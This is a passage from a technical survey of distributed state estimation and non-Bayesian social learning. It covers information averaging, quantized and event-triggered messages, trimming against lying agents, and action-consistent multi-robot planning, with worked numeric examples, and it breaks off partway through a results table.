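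Battistelli and Chisci (2014), in *Kullback–Leibler average, consensus on probability densities, and distributed state estimation*, had agents average Ω and q after each update. For Gaussian beliefs this is geometric pooling, the same operation as covariance intersection, so with one round per step their method is the diffusion filter with a likelihood weight of 1. They proved that if the network is connected and the state observable, every agent's average squared error stays bounded for any number of rounds per step. In the line with a sensor only at agent 3, with one round per step, agent 1's average squared error levels off at about 2.8, more than four times the central observer's 0.661.

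Information averaging succeeds where averaging estimates with fixed weights fails because agents weight estimates by their precision. Agent 1 is much less certain than agent 2, so it gives agent 2's prediction 59% of the weight instead of a third.

Battistelli and colleagues later combined the two methods. In their *hybrid* filter, agents average their predictions as in information averaging, but multiply the averaged new measurements by a weight, usually K. With one round per step and a weight of K, the hybrid filter is the diffusion filter with γ = K.

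### Why observability takes the place of mixing

The bound for finite-state models relied on mixing, measured by κ, because prediction shrank the KL divergence between two beliefs by at least a fixed factor. Gaussian beliefs about an unbounded number have no such factor. If two beliefs have the same variance V but different means, and the number grows by 1.2 per step with motion noise of variance 1, prediction multiplies their divergence by

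1.44V / (1.44V + 1)

When V = 1, the factor is 0.59, so prediction removes much of the disagreement. When V = 1,000, it is 0.9993, and the disagreement hardly changes because the variance of the motion noise is small compared with the uncertainty already in the beliefs. Collective observability and connectivity keep every agent's variance below some limit, so the factor stays below a fixed number less than 1.

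Battistelli and colleagues' proof for the hybrid filter, which also covers information averaging, uses the same idea:

1. After enough steps, some evidence from every sensor has reached every agent. Since the sensors jointly observe the state, each agent's information matrix stays above a fixed positive level. The motion noise keeps it below another.
2. Leaving out the noise for the moment, the proof measures the group's error by the sum of eⱼᵀΩⱼeⱼ, with fixed positive weights, where eⱼ is agent j's error. This counts an error for more if the agent is confident.
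3. Prediction multiplies the sum by a factor below 1. An unstable motion enlarges the error, but the motion noise lowers the agent's confidence by more than enough to compensate.
4. Averaging can't increase the sum, because agents weight each estimate by its information.
5. Old errors therefore die out exponentially. Each step adds noise of limited size, so the total stays bounded.

In step 3, the factor would approach 1 if the agent's information could fall to zero, as agent 1's can when it hears from no other agent.

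Battistelli and colleagues point out that this proof works even when the matrices Ωⱼ can't be interpreted as inverse covariances, so an agent can have a bounded error and still misjudge how large that error is.

### What extra rounds gain

Suppose again that all three agents in the line have a sensor and the number grows by 1.2 per step. The central observer's variance is 0.269. An end agent's average squared error depends on the method and on the number of rounds per step:

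| rounds per step | measurement averaging | information averaging | hybrid, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.334 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 0.332 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.316 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.312 | 0.269 |
| variance the agent states | 0.269 | 0.661 | 0.269 |

Information averaging gives the three readings together the weight of one, so the agents rely too much on their predictions. Even after infinitely many rounds, its error is 16% larger than the central observer's. With the other two methods, the excess disappears in that limit.

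Qian and colleagues proved that this happens generally with measurement averaging. Once the number of rounds m is at least the longest distance in the graph, the difference between an agent's error covariance and the central observer's is at most

M · qᵐ

where M is a constant that depends on the model, and q is no larger than the second eigenvalue ρ₂, or can be chosen as close to it as one likes. *Observation of Periodic Systems* (2023) extends the analysis to models that change periodically.

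The difference shrinks faster than this. In the table, the excess error under measurement averaging is multiplied by 4/9 each round, the square of ρ₂ = 2/3. This happens because the central observer weights the readings to minimise the error, and near a minimum, a small mistake in the weights raises the error in proportion to the square of the mistake. The mistakes shrink like ρ₂ᵐ, so the excess error shrinks like ρ₂²ᵐ. In a row of ten agents, the excess error halves about every ten rounds, while the slowest disagreement takes 21 rounds to halve.

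These bounds hold at all times with a fixed number of rounds, unlike the finite-state guarantee of Kalogerias and Petropulu, because here the readings make the effect of the filter's past errors fade.

A bounded error can still be far too large to be useful. Battilotti and colleagues simulated 30 agents in a chain that tracked a target moving in two directions. Five agents measured its position in one direction, and a single agent, the 25th, measured it in the other. They made the system unstable by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of F. The mean squared errors over a run of 150 steps were:

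| rounds per step | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| averaging estimates only | unbounded | unbounded | 0.029 |
| information averaging | 65,000 | 0.61 | 0.059 |
| hybrid, weight K | 14,000 | 0.16 | 0.029 |

The central observer's error was 0.029. Information averaging and the hybrid filter are both proven to have bounded error with one round per step, but neither was usable with one round, and all the methods needed at least 20 for acceptable errors. This simulation supports Battilotti and colleagues' conclusion that, in practice, how the error depends on the number of rounds matters more than whether it is bounded with one.

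### Wrong estimates and wrong uncertainties

The accuracy of an agent's estimate doesn't determine whether its reported variance is correct. With one round per step, the end agent's mean squared error is almost the same under measurement averaging (0.421) and information averaging (0.417). But the agent reports a variance of 0.269 under measurement averaging, which is too low, and 0.661 under information averaging, which is too high. As a result, its 95% intervals contain the true value 88% of the time under measurement averaging and 98.6% of the time under information averaging.

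The average drift is nearly equal too, at 0.28 and 0.27 nats, so you can't tell from drift alone which way an agent is wrong. Engineers call a filter *consistent* if its stated covariance is never smaller than the true one. A fusion rule with the same guarantee is called conservative.

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Kalman Filter with Ultimately Accurate Fused Measurement Covariance*, trace both faults to using the wrong noise variance for the averaged reading. After averaging, agent 1 holds a weighted mean of the three readings, with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the noise variance of the mean is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Measurement averaging uses 1/3, which would be right for equal weights, and information averaging uses 1, as if the agent had a single reading.

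Yang and colleagues fix this by computing the true noise covariance. This is difficult because an agent doesn't know what weights its neighbours' neighbours used, so they propose two methods. In the first, which sends less data, each agent draws artificial noise with the same statistics as its real sensor noise and sends it through the same rounds of averaging as its readings. Over many steps, the agent estimates the noise in its averaged readings from the spread of the averaged artificial noise. The second method replaces the random samples with a calculation that becomes exact as the agents keep averaging, but its messages grow with the square of the number of agents. For 20 agents and a state of four numbers, an agent sends 20 numbers per round under ordinary measurement averaging, 24 with the first method and 740 with the second. All three fall to four numbers per round once the covariances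 have settled, since only the averaged readings still change.

With the right covariance, the end agent in the line has an error of 0.412 with one round and reports exactly that error. Its drift falls from 0.28 to 0.21 nats, mostly because the stated variance is now correct, since the estimate is hardly more accurate. The error still approaches the central observer's as the number of rounds grows.

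The hybrid filter has a simpler safeguard. With a weight of K, it can count an agent's own reading too often, as the diffusion filter does. Battistelli and colleagues suggest that the agents instead estimate, by averaging, the fraction of the network that has sensors, and use its inverse as the weight. No reading then counts more than once, so the filter stays consistent. In the line, where every agent has a sensor, the weight would be 1 and the filter would be the same as information averaging. The safeguard therefore helps most in networks with many relays and few sensors.

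### Fixed weights from the exact correlations

All these methods either ignore the correlations between the agents' errors or assume the worst case. *Steady State Distributed Kalman Filter* (Rego, 2026) computes them instead. Before the network starts, a designer who knows the model, the sensors and the graph repeatedly updates the joint covariance of all the agents' errors until it stops changing. This gives each agent the best fixed weights for combining its neighbours' estimates with its own reading. While the filter runs, the agents send only their estimates, once per step.

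Rego tested the method on a ring of 20 agents, where the state was observable from all the agents' measurements combined but not from any one agent's. The method's steady-state error was lower than that of a filter from Battistelli and colleagues' family and close to that of a version that recalculates the weights at every step. In ten further runs with random models, the calculation converged after 36 to 124 iterations.

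The method's weights must be recalculated for the whole network whenever the graph or the sensors change. There is also no proof that the calculation always converges or that the resulting filter is stable. Rego describes the filter as optimal among those with fixed weights, but the calculation minimises each agent's own error one step at a time. That need not minimise the long-run error, because an agent's most accurate estimate isn't always the most useful message for its neighbours.

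## Fewer, delayed, lost or false messages

The previous sections assumed that every link works at every step and carries exact, true values. In practice, radios lose packets, batteries run down and some agents send false messages. If the hidden state is fixed, most of these faults only slow learning, and if it changes, they widen the existing gap between the agents' beliefs and the posterior that uses all the data. But a belief rounded to zero, a badly chosen summary or a single agent sending false messages can make a whole group certain of the wrong state.

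### Links that come and go

Suppose only one link of the line works at each step, chosen by a fair coin, and the two agents it joins both move to the average of their log-odds. The state is fixed and the likelihood weight is 3. Each exchange leaves the sum of the agents' log-odds unchanged, so every reading still ends up counting once for everyone, but this takes longer. The variance of an end agent's log-odds gap is 10 times that of a single log-likelihood ratio, compared with 3.6 times when both links always work. For agent 2, which would hold the centralised posterior if both links always worked, it is 4 times. Neither variance grows with time, so the drift still goes to zero.

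Mitra and colleagues proved that their minimum-belief rule keeps its guaranteed rejection rate if the links that work during each window of T steps together connect every agent to every other. In *On Increasing Self-Confidence in Non-Bayesian Social Learning over Time-Varying Directed Graphs* (2018), ten agents form a line at every third step and have no links in between, and only agent 1 gets informative readings. All ten learn the true state in about 1,000 steps, even when they give their neighbours less and less weight over time. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri showed in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (2020) that such regular windows make beliefs agree even when nobody can identify the true state, but that agents can learn the true state without such windows.

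İnan, Kayaalp and colleagues (2022), in *Social Learning under Randomized Collaborations*, studied agents that each listen to one random neighbour per step. Belief in a false state vanishes at the same rate as when they listen to all their neighbours, even if each agent replaces its own belief with the neighbour's. In a simulation with ten agents, four of them with informative sensors, the log-odds in favour of the true state grew by about the predicted 4.55 per step.

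Copying causes a large loss that the rejection rate does not measure. A copied belief contains only one reading per step, collected by whichever agent held it at the time. If all sensors are equally good, an agent that copies has only as much evidence as an isolated agent. In the line, an agent that copies errs 2% of the time after ten steps, compared with 0.014% for the central observer. Copying therefore helps only agents with poor sensors. Averaging with the neighbour recovers part of the loss.

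If the state moves, changing links leave a lasting gap, but the gap stays bounded. For two states, the bound on the log-odds gap is derived one step at a time, so it holds for any sequence of links. An agent in the line that loses all its links counts its own reading three times and misses the other two, which raises its total miscount from 2 to 4. With a flip probability of 0.1, the bound therefore doubles from 13.9 to 27.7. If the state is a number that can grow without limit, an agent without a sensor still needs regular contact with other agents to keep its gap bounded.

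Agents can also change their weights and pooling rules over time. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, proved that such agents still learn the truth on a fixed graph under fairly general conditions, even if one averages arithmetically and another geometrically. But with some of these rules, a single uninformed agent can make the whole network learn more slowly than exponentially.

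### Beliefs rounded to a few bits

Suppose an agent has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and it rounds its belief down to a multiple of 1/256 to send it in 8 bits. If its readings for the false state ever outnumber those for the true state by four, its belief in the true state is 1/257, and it sends a zero. Geometric pooling then permanently spreads the zero to every agent, and the drift becomes infinite. The probability that an agent ever reaches such a lead from its own readings is 1/256. More bits make this failure rarer but don't rule it out. With 12 bits, it takes a lead of six, which has probability 1/4,096.

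Mitra, Richards and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Inference with Sparse and Quantized Communication*, cite a simulation with this kind of failure, in which a geometric rule found the truth with 12 bits per state and settled on a false state with 8. They avoid it by rounding up:

1. For each state, an agent remembers the last value it sent, starting from 1.
2. If its belief has fallen below that value, it divides the range from zero to that value into equal bins and sends the number of the bin that contains its belief. One bit gives two bins.
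3. The receivers take the upper end of the bin as the new value and apply the minimum-belief rule.

The value the receivers hold never reaches zero, and all agents learn the truth even with one bit per state. But one bit can at most halve the value, so rejection can't spread faster than ln 2 = 0.693 per step. In a test on three agents in a line, only agent 1 had an informative sensor, which was right 80% of the time. It rejected the false state at a rate of 0.83, while the other two rejected it at only 0.693. Two bits would have removed this limit. One bit per state was also enough for all agents to learn the truth in a ring of 100 agents with 20 possible states, where agents could send only every 20 steps and only four could identify the truth alone.

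Other rules for rounding also work. Toghani and Uribe (2021), in *Communication-efficient Distributed Cooperative Learning with Compressed Beliefs*, proved exponential convergence for a rule that accepts many kinds of compression. In simulations, the rule cut the transmitted bits to 5–10% of the uncompressed total.

For a moving state, agents can round log-odds instead of probabilities. In the line with a flip probability of 0.1 and a likelihood weight of 3, an agent's log-odds before pooling always lie between −6.4 and 6.4. Rounded to the nearest half, they fit in 5 bits, and the rounding adds an error of at most 0.25 per step. The total rounding error in an agent's log-odds persists but stays small, at most 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, because prediction shrinks old errors by at least a fifth each step.

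### Beliefs about one state only

An agent may share its belief about only one state, to save bandwidth or, as *Memory-Aware Social Learning under Partial Information Sharing* (2023) suggests, for privacy. The receiver then has to guess how the sender divides the remaining probability among the other states.

*Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) found that agents who share their belief in only one state can become certain of it when it is false, if it is close enough to the true state. For example, suppose a sensor reports 1 with probability 0.7 in state A, 0.8 in state B and 0.2 in state C. The true state is B, but the agents share only their belief in A and split the rest equally between B and C, in their own beliefs as well as their neighbours'. Each update then compares A with an even mixture of B and C, which predicts a 1 half the time.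 The real frequency of 80% is closer to A's 70% than to the mixture's 50%, so the log-odds of A rise by an average of 0.17 per step until every agent is certain of A. If the shared state is the true one, the agents learn it, as the 2019 version of the paper showed.

The problem disappears if the agents vary which state they report on. In *Distributed Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (2024), agents share their belief about one randomly chosen state at each step. Each agent also stores an estimate of its neighbours' full beliefs and updates it one entry at a time. Each message contains a single number, but the guaranteed rejection rate is the same as when agents send their full beliefs under the minimum-belief rule.

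### Messages sent only when they change something

If a neighbour can already predict an agent's belief, sending it is a waste. Battistelli, Chisci and colleagues (2019), in *Event-triggered distributed Bayes filter*, turn this into a rule:

1. Each agent keeps a copy of the last belief it sent and carries the copy forward through the prediction step. Its neighbours do the same, so both ends of a link hold the same copy.
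2. After updating on a new reading, the agent computes the KL divergence of the copy from its current belief.
3. If the divergence exceeds a threshold τ, it sends its belief. Otherwise it stays silent.
4. The neighbours of a silent agent pool its copy instead, after making it less confident by raising it to the power 1/(1 + δ) and rescaling.

Suppose an agent in the line last sent a belief of 0.8, the state flips with probability 0.1, and the threshold τ is 0.15 nats. One step later the copy is 0.74. A new reading of 1 raises the agent's belief to 0.919, which is 0.105 nats from the copy, so the agent stays silent. A reading of 0 lowers the belief to 0.416, which is 0.233 nats away, so it sends. A neighbour that knew the agent's sensor model could infer from the silence that the reading was 1.

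For linear Gaussian models, Battistelli and colleagues proved that every agent's average squared error stays bounded under nearly the same conditions as with constant messages, which are a connected network and collective observability. The proof requires a large enough δ, about 1 for τ = 0.15, which means a silent neighbour's information gets half its usual weight. In a simulation, 20 sensors and 80 relays tracked a target in a square 5 km wide. Sending 30% of the messages gave an error close to that from sending all of them, and lower than that from sending equally few at random or at fixed intervals.

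When the state is fixed, agents can skip far more messages. In the 2020 paper by Mitra and colleagues, an agent sends a neighbor its belief in a state only if that belief is well below the last value that either of them sent the other. In a test with three agents in a line, only agent 1 had an informative sensor. Agent 1 sent its belief in the false state to agent 2 seven times in 4,000 steps, and agent 2 sent its own to agent 3 six times. The agents rejected the false state at the same long-run rate as with constant messages. But agent 1 must have gone at least 500 steps without sending that belief at some point, and the theorems don't limit how far beliefs lag during such a gap.

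Agents still learn at the same rate if the gaps between possible messages grow as a power of the number of messages. If each gap is twice the last, the guaranteed rate falls by a factor of 4 for every link between an agent and the informed one. *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019) had already analysed growing gaps for messages sent on a fixed schedule. Growing gaps don't work when the hidden state changes over time, because old readings become unreliable. If the state flips with probability 0.1 at each step, a reading that is ten steps old is right about the present state only 53% of the time.

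### Gating messages between learning agents

*When to Communicate* tests a trigger of this kind in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn their behaviour by trial and error. Each agent is a neural network that turns its memory into a probability distribution over eight categories, whose meaning it learns during training. One agent sends a message to another if the KL divergence between their beliefs at the previous step exceeds a threshold. The main task is a search for a stationary prey on a grid, by agents that see only the cells around them. The paper compares the trigger with IC3Net, in which agents learn when to send, and with CommNet, in which they always send. Success means that every agent reaches the prey in time:

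| method | success, 5 agents on a 10 × 10 grid | success, 10 agents on a 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 89% | 31% |
| KL trigger, threshold 0.1 | 86% | 28% |
| KL trigger, threshold 0.3 | 85% | 35% |
| KL trigger, threshold 0.5 | 87% | 42% |
| KL trigger, threshold 1.0 | 87% | 35% |
| CommNet | 18% | 0% |
| no messages | 0% | 0% |

On the larger grid, the best threshold beat IC3Net by 11 percentage points. The agents communicated about 38% of the time, far less than with constant messages but more than with IC3Net. On the smaller grid, IC3Net did better at every threshold. In another task, where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the trigger fired at every step whatever the threshold, so the method's higher reward there must come from the added belief layer.

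The evidence for the trigger is weak. The IC3Net baseline needed 75 steps on the larger grid, while its developers had reported 52, so a better-tuned version might well have beaten the trigger. According to the paper, all agents communicate at the first step because their starting beliefs are identical, but identical beliefs have a divergence of zero, so under the formula none of them would communicate. The trigger also needs both agents' latest beliefs, so without a central computer they would have to exchange eight numbers at every step just to decide whether to communicate. The trigger of Battistelli and colleagues avoids this, because the sender compares its belief only with its own last message.

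### Lost and late messages

In some methods, agents give away shares of their evidence, and a share is lost if the message carrying it is lost. Mojica-Nava, Yanguas-Rojas and Uribe (2020), in *Robust Asynchronous and Network-Independent Cooperative Learning*, prevent this by having agents send running totals. Suppose agent 1 gives agent 2 log-odds of 0.46 at one step and 0.31 at the next. It sends the totals so far, 0.46 and then 0.77, each with a time stamp. If the first message is lost, agent 2 subtracts the last total it recorded, zero, from 0.77 and recovers both shares. Agents also send running totals of a second quantity, which starts at 1 for each agent and spreads in the same way, and use it to correct for uneven mixing.

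Mojica-Nava and colleagues proved that every agent rejects false states at a rate that doesn't depend on the shape of the network, provided that delays have an upper limit, links fail only a limited number of times in a row, agents sleep only for a limited time, and messages arrive in order. In simulations with four agents, each link lost 10% or 20% of its messages, and agents were awake 50% or 90% of the time. All the agents settled on the best state, but those that slept more took longer and relapsed more often. The proof gives almost no information about how long this takes. With the limits used in the simulations, the reduction in disagreement it guarantees is less than one part in 10^507 per step.

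If the state changes over time, running totals no longer work, but a receiver can use the transition rule to update the last belief it received, as in the event-triggered filter. Lost messages especially harm that filter because its receivers take silence to mean that little has changed. If the message with the belief of 0.416 is lost, the neighbours keep using a copy that started from 0.8. The sender compares its belief with 0.416, so it may not correct the error for several steps. Acknowledgements, or a compulsory message every few steps, would limit the error.

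Timing can also make learning fail when agents copy one another and have only one reading each. *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (2014) notes that if all agents announce an opinion at the start, the group very probably settles on the majority opinion, which is usually right. If they start with no opinion and wake up one at a time, everyone may copy the first to speak. When that happens and each reading is correct 80% of the time, the whole group is wrong 20% of the time, however large it is.

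### Agents that send false beliefs

Averaging does not protect honest agents from one that sends false beliefs. Suppose agent 3 in the line always reports a probability of one in a million for the true state, while the other two agents report honestly and pool geometrically with a likelihood weight of 1. Their log-odds for the truth settle around −7.2 for agent 1 and −9.7 for agent 2, so both stay nearly certain of the wrong state however many readings they take. The plain minimum-belief rule is even more vulnerable, because every agent adopts the lowest belief it hears.

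Mitra and colleagues protect the minimum-belief rule by trimming. They assume that at most f of any honest agent's neighbours are liars. The liars may know everything, cooperate and send different lies to different agents. For each state, an honest agent discards the f highest and the f lowest beliefs among its neighbours before taking the minimum.

An agent that relies on its neighbours needs at least 2f + 1 of them, because with only 2f, the f liars could mirror the f honest neighbours and the agent couldn't tell which half to trust. An agent with fewer ignores them all. After trimming, each remaining belief is honest or lies between two honest ones, so the liars can't push the result outside the range of the honest neighbours' beliefs.

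The network as a whole needs similar redundancy. In any group of agents that can't distinguish two given states by themselves, at least one member must have 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. Unless every agent can distinguish the two states, this requires at least 2f + 1 agents that can. A computer can check the condition quickly. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that the same condition is central to estimating a fixed quantity despite liars, and conjectures that it will matter for other kinds of distributed learning.

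In a simulation with nine agents and three states, one agent began at step 20 to report a belief of 0.1 in the true state and 0.45 in each of the others. Honest agents that used arithmetic or geometric averaging never recovered, while those that trimmed extreme reports learned the true state.

Trimming also discards honest evidence, so the guaranteed rejection rate is that of the slowest honest agent that can distinguish the states, not the fastest. In the line, no agent has three neighbours, so guarding against one liar means ignoring all messages, and each agent falls behind the central observer as fast as if it were alone. Trimming stops protecting an agent as soon as f + 1 neighbours report almost no belief in the true state, because it removes only f of those reports and the agent adopts the remaining one.

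## Agents that act on differing beliefs

In most of the examples so far, the agents only observe the hidden state. Robots also act, and their actions can change the state. To predict the next state, an agent needs to know what its teammates did, but it often sees only its neighbours' actions. It must also choose an action that fits its teammates' actions, although they may hold different beliefs. The unseen actions add a bounded amount to the drift, but mismatched actions can greatly reduce a team's performance even when the drift is tiny.

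### Predicting without seeing every action

Suppose the state in the line flips with probability 0.1 when agent 3 rests and 0.3 when it pushes, and agent 3 pushes half the time. Agent 2 sees agent 3's action but agent 1 doesn't, so agent 1 predicts with the average flip probability, 0.2. Kayaalp and colleagues generalised this in their 2023 work on policy evaluation. Each agent knows its neighbours' actions and averages the transition rule over the other agents' possible actions, weighting each combination by its probability under their policies. The rest of the diffusion filter stays the same.

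These weights are approximate too. Agent 1 can't know what agent 3 believes, so the formula assumes that agent 3 acts as if it were certain of the state. Agent 1 also needs to know everyone's policy, unless it already has an averaged transition rule.

Kayaalp and colleagues proved that the average drift of every agent is in the long run at most

2 · √K · γ · λ · C / (1 − κ) + (K − d) · τ / (1 − κ)

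The first term is the earlier bound for the diffusion filter, with κ now the largest forgetting coefficient under any joint action. The second term comes from the unseen actions. Here d is the smallest number of neighbours of any agent, counting the agent itself. If an agent also saw the actions of agents one hop further away, the logarithm of each probability in its transition rule would change by at most τ.

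The proof changes only in the part that shows the old drift shrinks. Agent k's prediction now differs from the central observer's because its old belief was different and because it used the averaged rule. The first difference still shrinks by the factor κ. The second adds at most τ for each hop beyond the agent's neighbours, and there are at most K − d such hops, so each step adds up to (K − d) · τ to the drift. These errors build up over time as those from miscounted readings do.

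In the line, the end agents have d = 2, so K − d = 1. The largest change in a log-probability is ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 and κ is 0.8, so the unseen actions add 3.5 nats to a bound that was already 56 nats. Their actual effect is much smaller. If agent 1 assigns probability 0.8 to state 1, it predicts 0.68, while the correct prediction is 0.74 if agent 3 rested and 0.62 if it pushed. In both cases the error adds less than 0.01 nats.

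The factor K − d is a worst case. In a random graph where every agent has N neighbours, the factor grows only like log K / log N, because each hop reaches many new agents. Kayaalp and colleagues give this rate for any network in which every agent has N neighbours, but it fails in a ring, where every agent has two neighbours and the farthest agent is K/2 links away. The theorem also excludes actions that make an otherwise impossible change possible. If a valve can open only when agent 3 turns it, the probability of its opening is zero when agent 3 rests, and no finite τ is large enough.

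### From beliefs to learned values

Kayaalp and colleagues use these beliefs for *policy evaluation*, in which a team with a fixed policy learns how much reward to expect. The value of a belief is the expected sum of future rewards, averaged over the agents and discounted so that later rewards count for less. Each agent estimates the value as a weighted sum of features of its belief, and improves the weights at every step:

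1. It adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of its prediction for the next step.
2. It subtracts the value it had given its present belief. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*.
3. It adjusts its weights to reduce this error, and also shrinks them towards zero.
4. It averages its weights with its neighbours'.

Kayaalp and colleagues compare the result with a baseline in which a central computer learns the values from the centralised posterior while the agents still act on their local beliefs. They prove that the agents' weights stay close together when the learning rate is small, and that the distance from the agents' average to the baseline is at most proportional to √(1 − e^(−B)), where B is the bound on drift. The distance is therefore zero when all agents hear each other with equal weights and γ = K.

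For sparser networks, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. If the features are the belief's own probabilities and the discount factor is 0.9, the theorem's bound on the difference between the weights is about 1,500 times the largest possible reward when B is large, but no true value exceeds 10 times that reward. B would have to be below 0.00005 nats to reduce the bound to 10 times the largest reward.

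The theorem also requires the agents to shrink their weights heavily. In a problem with one state and a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is 10, but agents with the required shrinkage would learn 0.69. The agents' estimates would be close to the baseline's, but both would be far too low. Kayaalp and colleagues leave open whether the proof needs the shrinkage.

### The target-tracking test

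The method was tested with eight agents, each a fixed sensor on a 10 × 10 grid. A target moves around the grid and tries to evade them. At each step, every agent gets a noisy reading, shares its belief, and aims a jamming beam at the cell it thinks most likely to contain the target. Readings are more accurate when the target is near. A hit earns a reward of 1 and a near miss 0.2. The target prefers cells far from the average position of the beams. The likelihood weight was 8, and the results are averages over three runs.

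The agents' weights quickly became nearly equal. Their squared temporal-difference error was similar to the error of the baseline that learned from the centralised posterior. Agents that also acted on the centralised posterior had a larger error, which Kayaalp and colleagues attribute to the different policy those agents followed.

The test shows that the agents can learn without a central computer and end up with estimates about as self-consistent as the baseline's. It doesn't show how well they track, because Kayaalp and colleagues don't report the number of hits or how far the beliefs drift from the posterior that uses all the data, and they include no agents that don't share their beliefs for comparison. A small temporal-difference error isn't evidence of good tracking, since a team that never hits anything can predict its reward perfectly.

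The target was also easy for belief sharing, because old evidence about it is of little use. It can jump to any cell, and it is only twice as likely to move to a nearby cell as to a distant one equally far from the beams. From this I calculate that κ is at most 0.5. The shrinkage was 0.0001, far below what the theorem requires for any realistic discount factor, so the experiment is not a test of the theorem.

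### When a tiny drift costs a lot

A single agent loses little from a small error in its belief, because the error changes its choice only near the threshold between two actions, where both are almost equally good. In a team, a small error can push one agent across the threshold but not the others, so they choose different actions.

Suppose two robots carry a long pipe to a fork in a corridor. One branch is blocked, and the hidden state is which one. The robots earn 10 if both take the clear branch and nothing if both take the blocked one. If they split up, they break the pipe and lose 50. Each robot chooses the joint action that is best under its own belief and does its part.

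Suppose the centralised posterior gives the right branch a 51% chance of being clear. Robot 1 holds this belief, but robot 2 believes 49%, a drift of 0.0008 nats. Robot 1 goes right, robot 2 goes left, and the team loses 50. If both had gone left, the team would have lost only 0.2 on average compared with both going right. Now suppose the posterior is 99% and robot 2 believes 60%. Its drift is 0.46 nats, almost 600 times as large, but both robots go right and lose nothing.

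The same thing happens when each robot has one private reading that is right 80% of the time. The average payoffs depend on what both robots believed before their readings:

| what the robots do | right branch clear with probability 50% | right branch clear with probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| each follows its own belief | −9.6 | 9.0 |
| both ignore their readings and go right | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| they share their readings first | 8.0 | 9.28 |

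With a 50% prior, the readings differ 32% of the time, and the pipe breaks whenever they do. The robots would do better to ignore their readings. With a 90% prior, a single reading of "left" isn't strong enough to change what either robot does, so they always do the same thing.

Messias, Spaan and Lima, in *Exploiting Sparse Dependencies for Communication Reduction in Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty*, point out that bounds on belief errors, such as Boyen and Koller's, don't carry over directly to decisions for this reason. They address this by finding the thresholds in advance. In their example, two agents must pass a package through an opening, which works only if both are there and act at the same moment. An agent that is probably in the wrong place should move, whatever its partner believes. An agent that is unsure should check its position. An agent needs to know about its partner,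 and so has to communicate, only when it is fairly sure of being at the opening.

### Checking that the actions will match

Vadim Indelman's group at the Technion developed a test that two robots can run before they act. Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, call it VerifyAC. Here is how it works for robot 1 at the fork, with a 90% prior and a reading of "left":

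1. Robot 1 finds the joint action that its own belief favours. It gives the right branch a probability of 0.69, so it favours both going right.
2. For every reading that robot 2 might have, robot 1 works out what robot 2 would favour. Robot 2 would believe either 0.97 or 0.69, and favour both going right in either case.
3. Robot 2 doesn't know robot 1's reading. So robot 1 also works out, for each reading that robot 2 might imagine, what robot 2 would expect robot 1 to favour. The answer is again both going right.

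All the answers agree, so the robots go right without sending a message. With a 50% prior, the second step fails because robot 2 might have read the opposite. The robots then exchange data and repeat the test, in a procedure called EnforceAC. If their readings were "right" and "left", both now have a 50% belief and the two branches are equally good, so they also need a fixed tie-breaking rule.

Kundu and colleagues proved that EnforceAC always ends after finitely many exchanges, with both robots choosing the same joint action. That action is the best one given what each robot knows by then, even if their beliefs still differ. The proof covers two robots that know each other's sensor models and exchange messages instantly and without errors. The group leaves larger teams to future work.

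The test is hard to pass because every possible reading must favour the same action. Kundu and colleagues also offer a relaxed version, which requires only some of the readings to favour it, and a faster one that checks only a sample. The relaxed version needs fewer messages but carries some risk of a clash. At the fork with a 50% prior, each robot gives the other a 68% chance of having the same reading. A test that required only a better than even chance would let both robots go, and the team would again get −9.6.

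### Matching the choice that all the data would support

Robots can agree on the wrong action. With a 90% prior, both robots read "left" 10% of the time. The centralised posterior for the right branch is then only 0.36, but VerifyAC finds no conflict and sends both robots right. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, a later paper from the same group, has each agent look for the action that all the data together would favour:

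1. The agent lists every set of data that its teammate might hold and hasn't shared. For each set, it computes the belief that would follow from all the data and the best joint action under that belief.
2. It adds up the probabilities to find how likely each joint action is to be the best. If the likeliest one has a probability of at least 1 − ε, it chooses that action. Otherwise it asks to communicate.
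3. It runs the same calculation from its teammate's position, to find the probability that the teammate will choose the same action.
4. It estimates how much its expected reward differs from what it would be with all the data. If the difference exceeds a second threshold δ, the agents share data even though they already agree on the action.

At the fork with a 90% prior, a robot that reads "right" is certain that going right is best. A robot that reads "left" gives a 62% probability that going right is best, so with ε = 0.3 it asks to communicate. The robots exchange readings whenever at least one has read "left", which happens 42% of the time, and their average payoff rises from 9.0 to 9.28. Communicating is worthwhile if each exchange reduces the payoff by less than 0.67.

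The thresholds do not depend on the stakes, so an agent with ε = 0.3 accepts the same risk of a wrong choice whether the penalty for a mistake is 3 or 50. The paper also estimates the chance of full success by multiplying the probability that the action is best by the probability that the teammate chooses it. This assumes the two events are independent, but both depend on the same unseen data. In the fork example with a 50% prior, ε = 0.4 and ties going to the left, a robot that has read "right" finds that each probability is 68%, which gives a product of 46%. But both events happen exactly when the other robot has also read "right", so the correct figure is 68%.

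The group tested the method on two agents that look for fires on a grid, with sensors that are right 75% of the time. The reward is higher the less uncertain the agents are about where the fires are. On a 4 × 4 grid, with two unshared readings per agent at the start, 75 runs of four planning sessions gave these averages:

| method | sessions with mismatched actions | sessions with communication | reward, judged with all the data |
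|---|---|---|---|
| everyone shares everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |
| no communication | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
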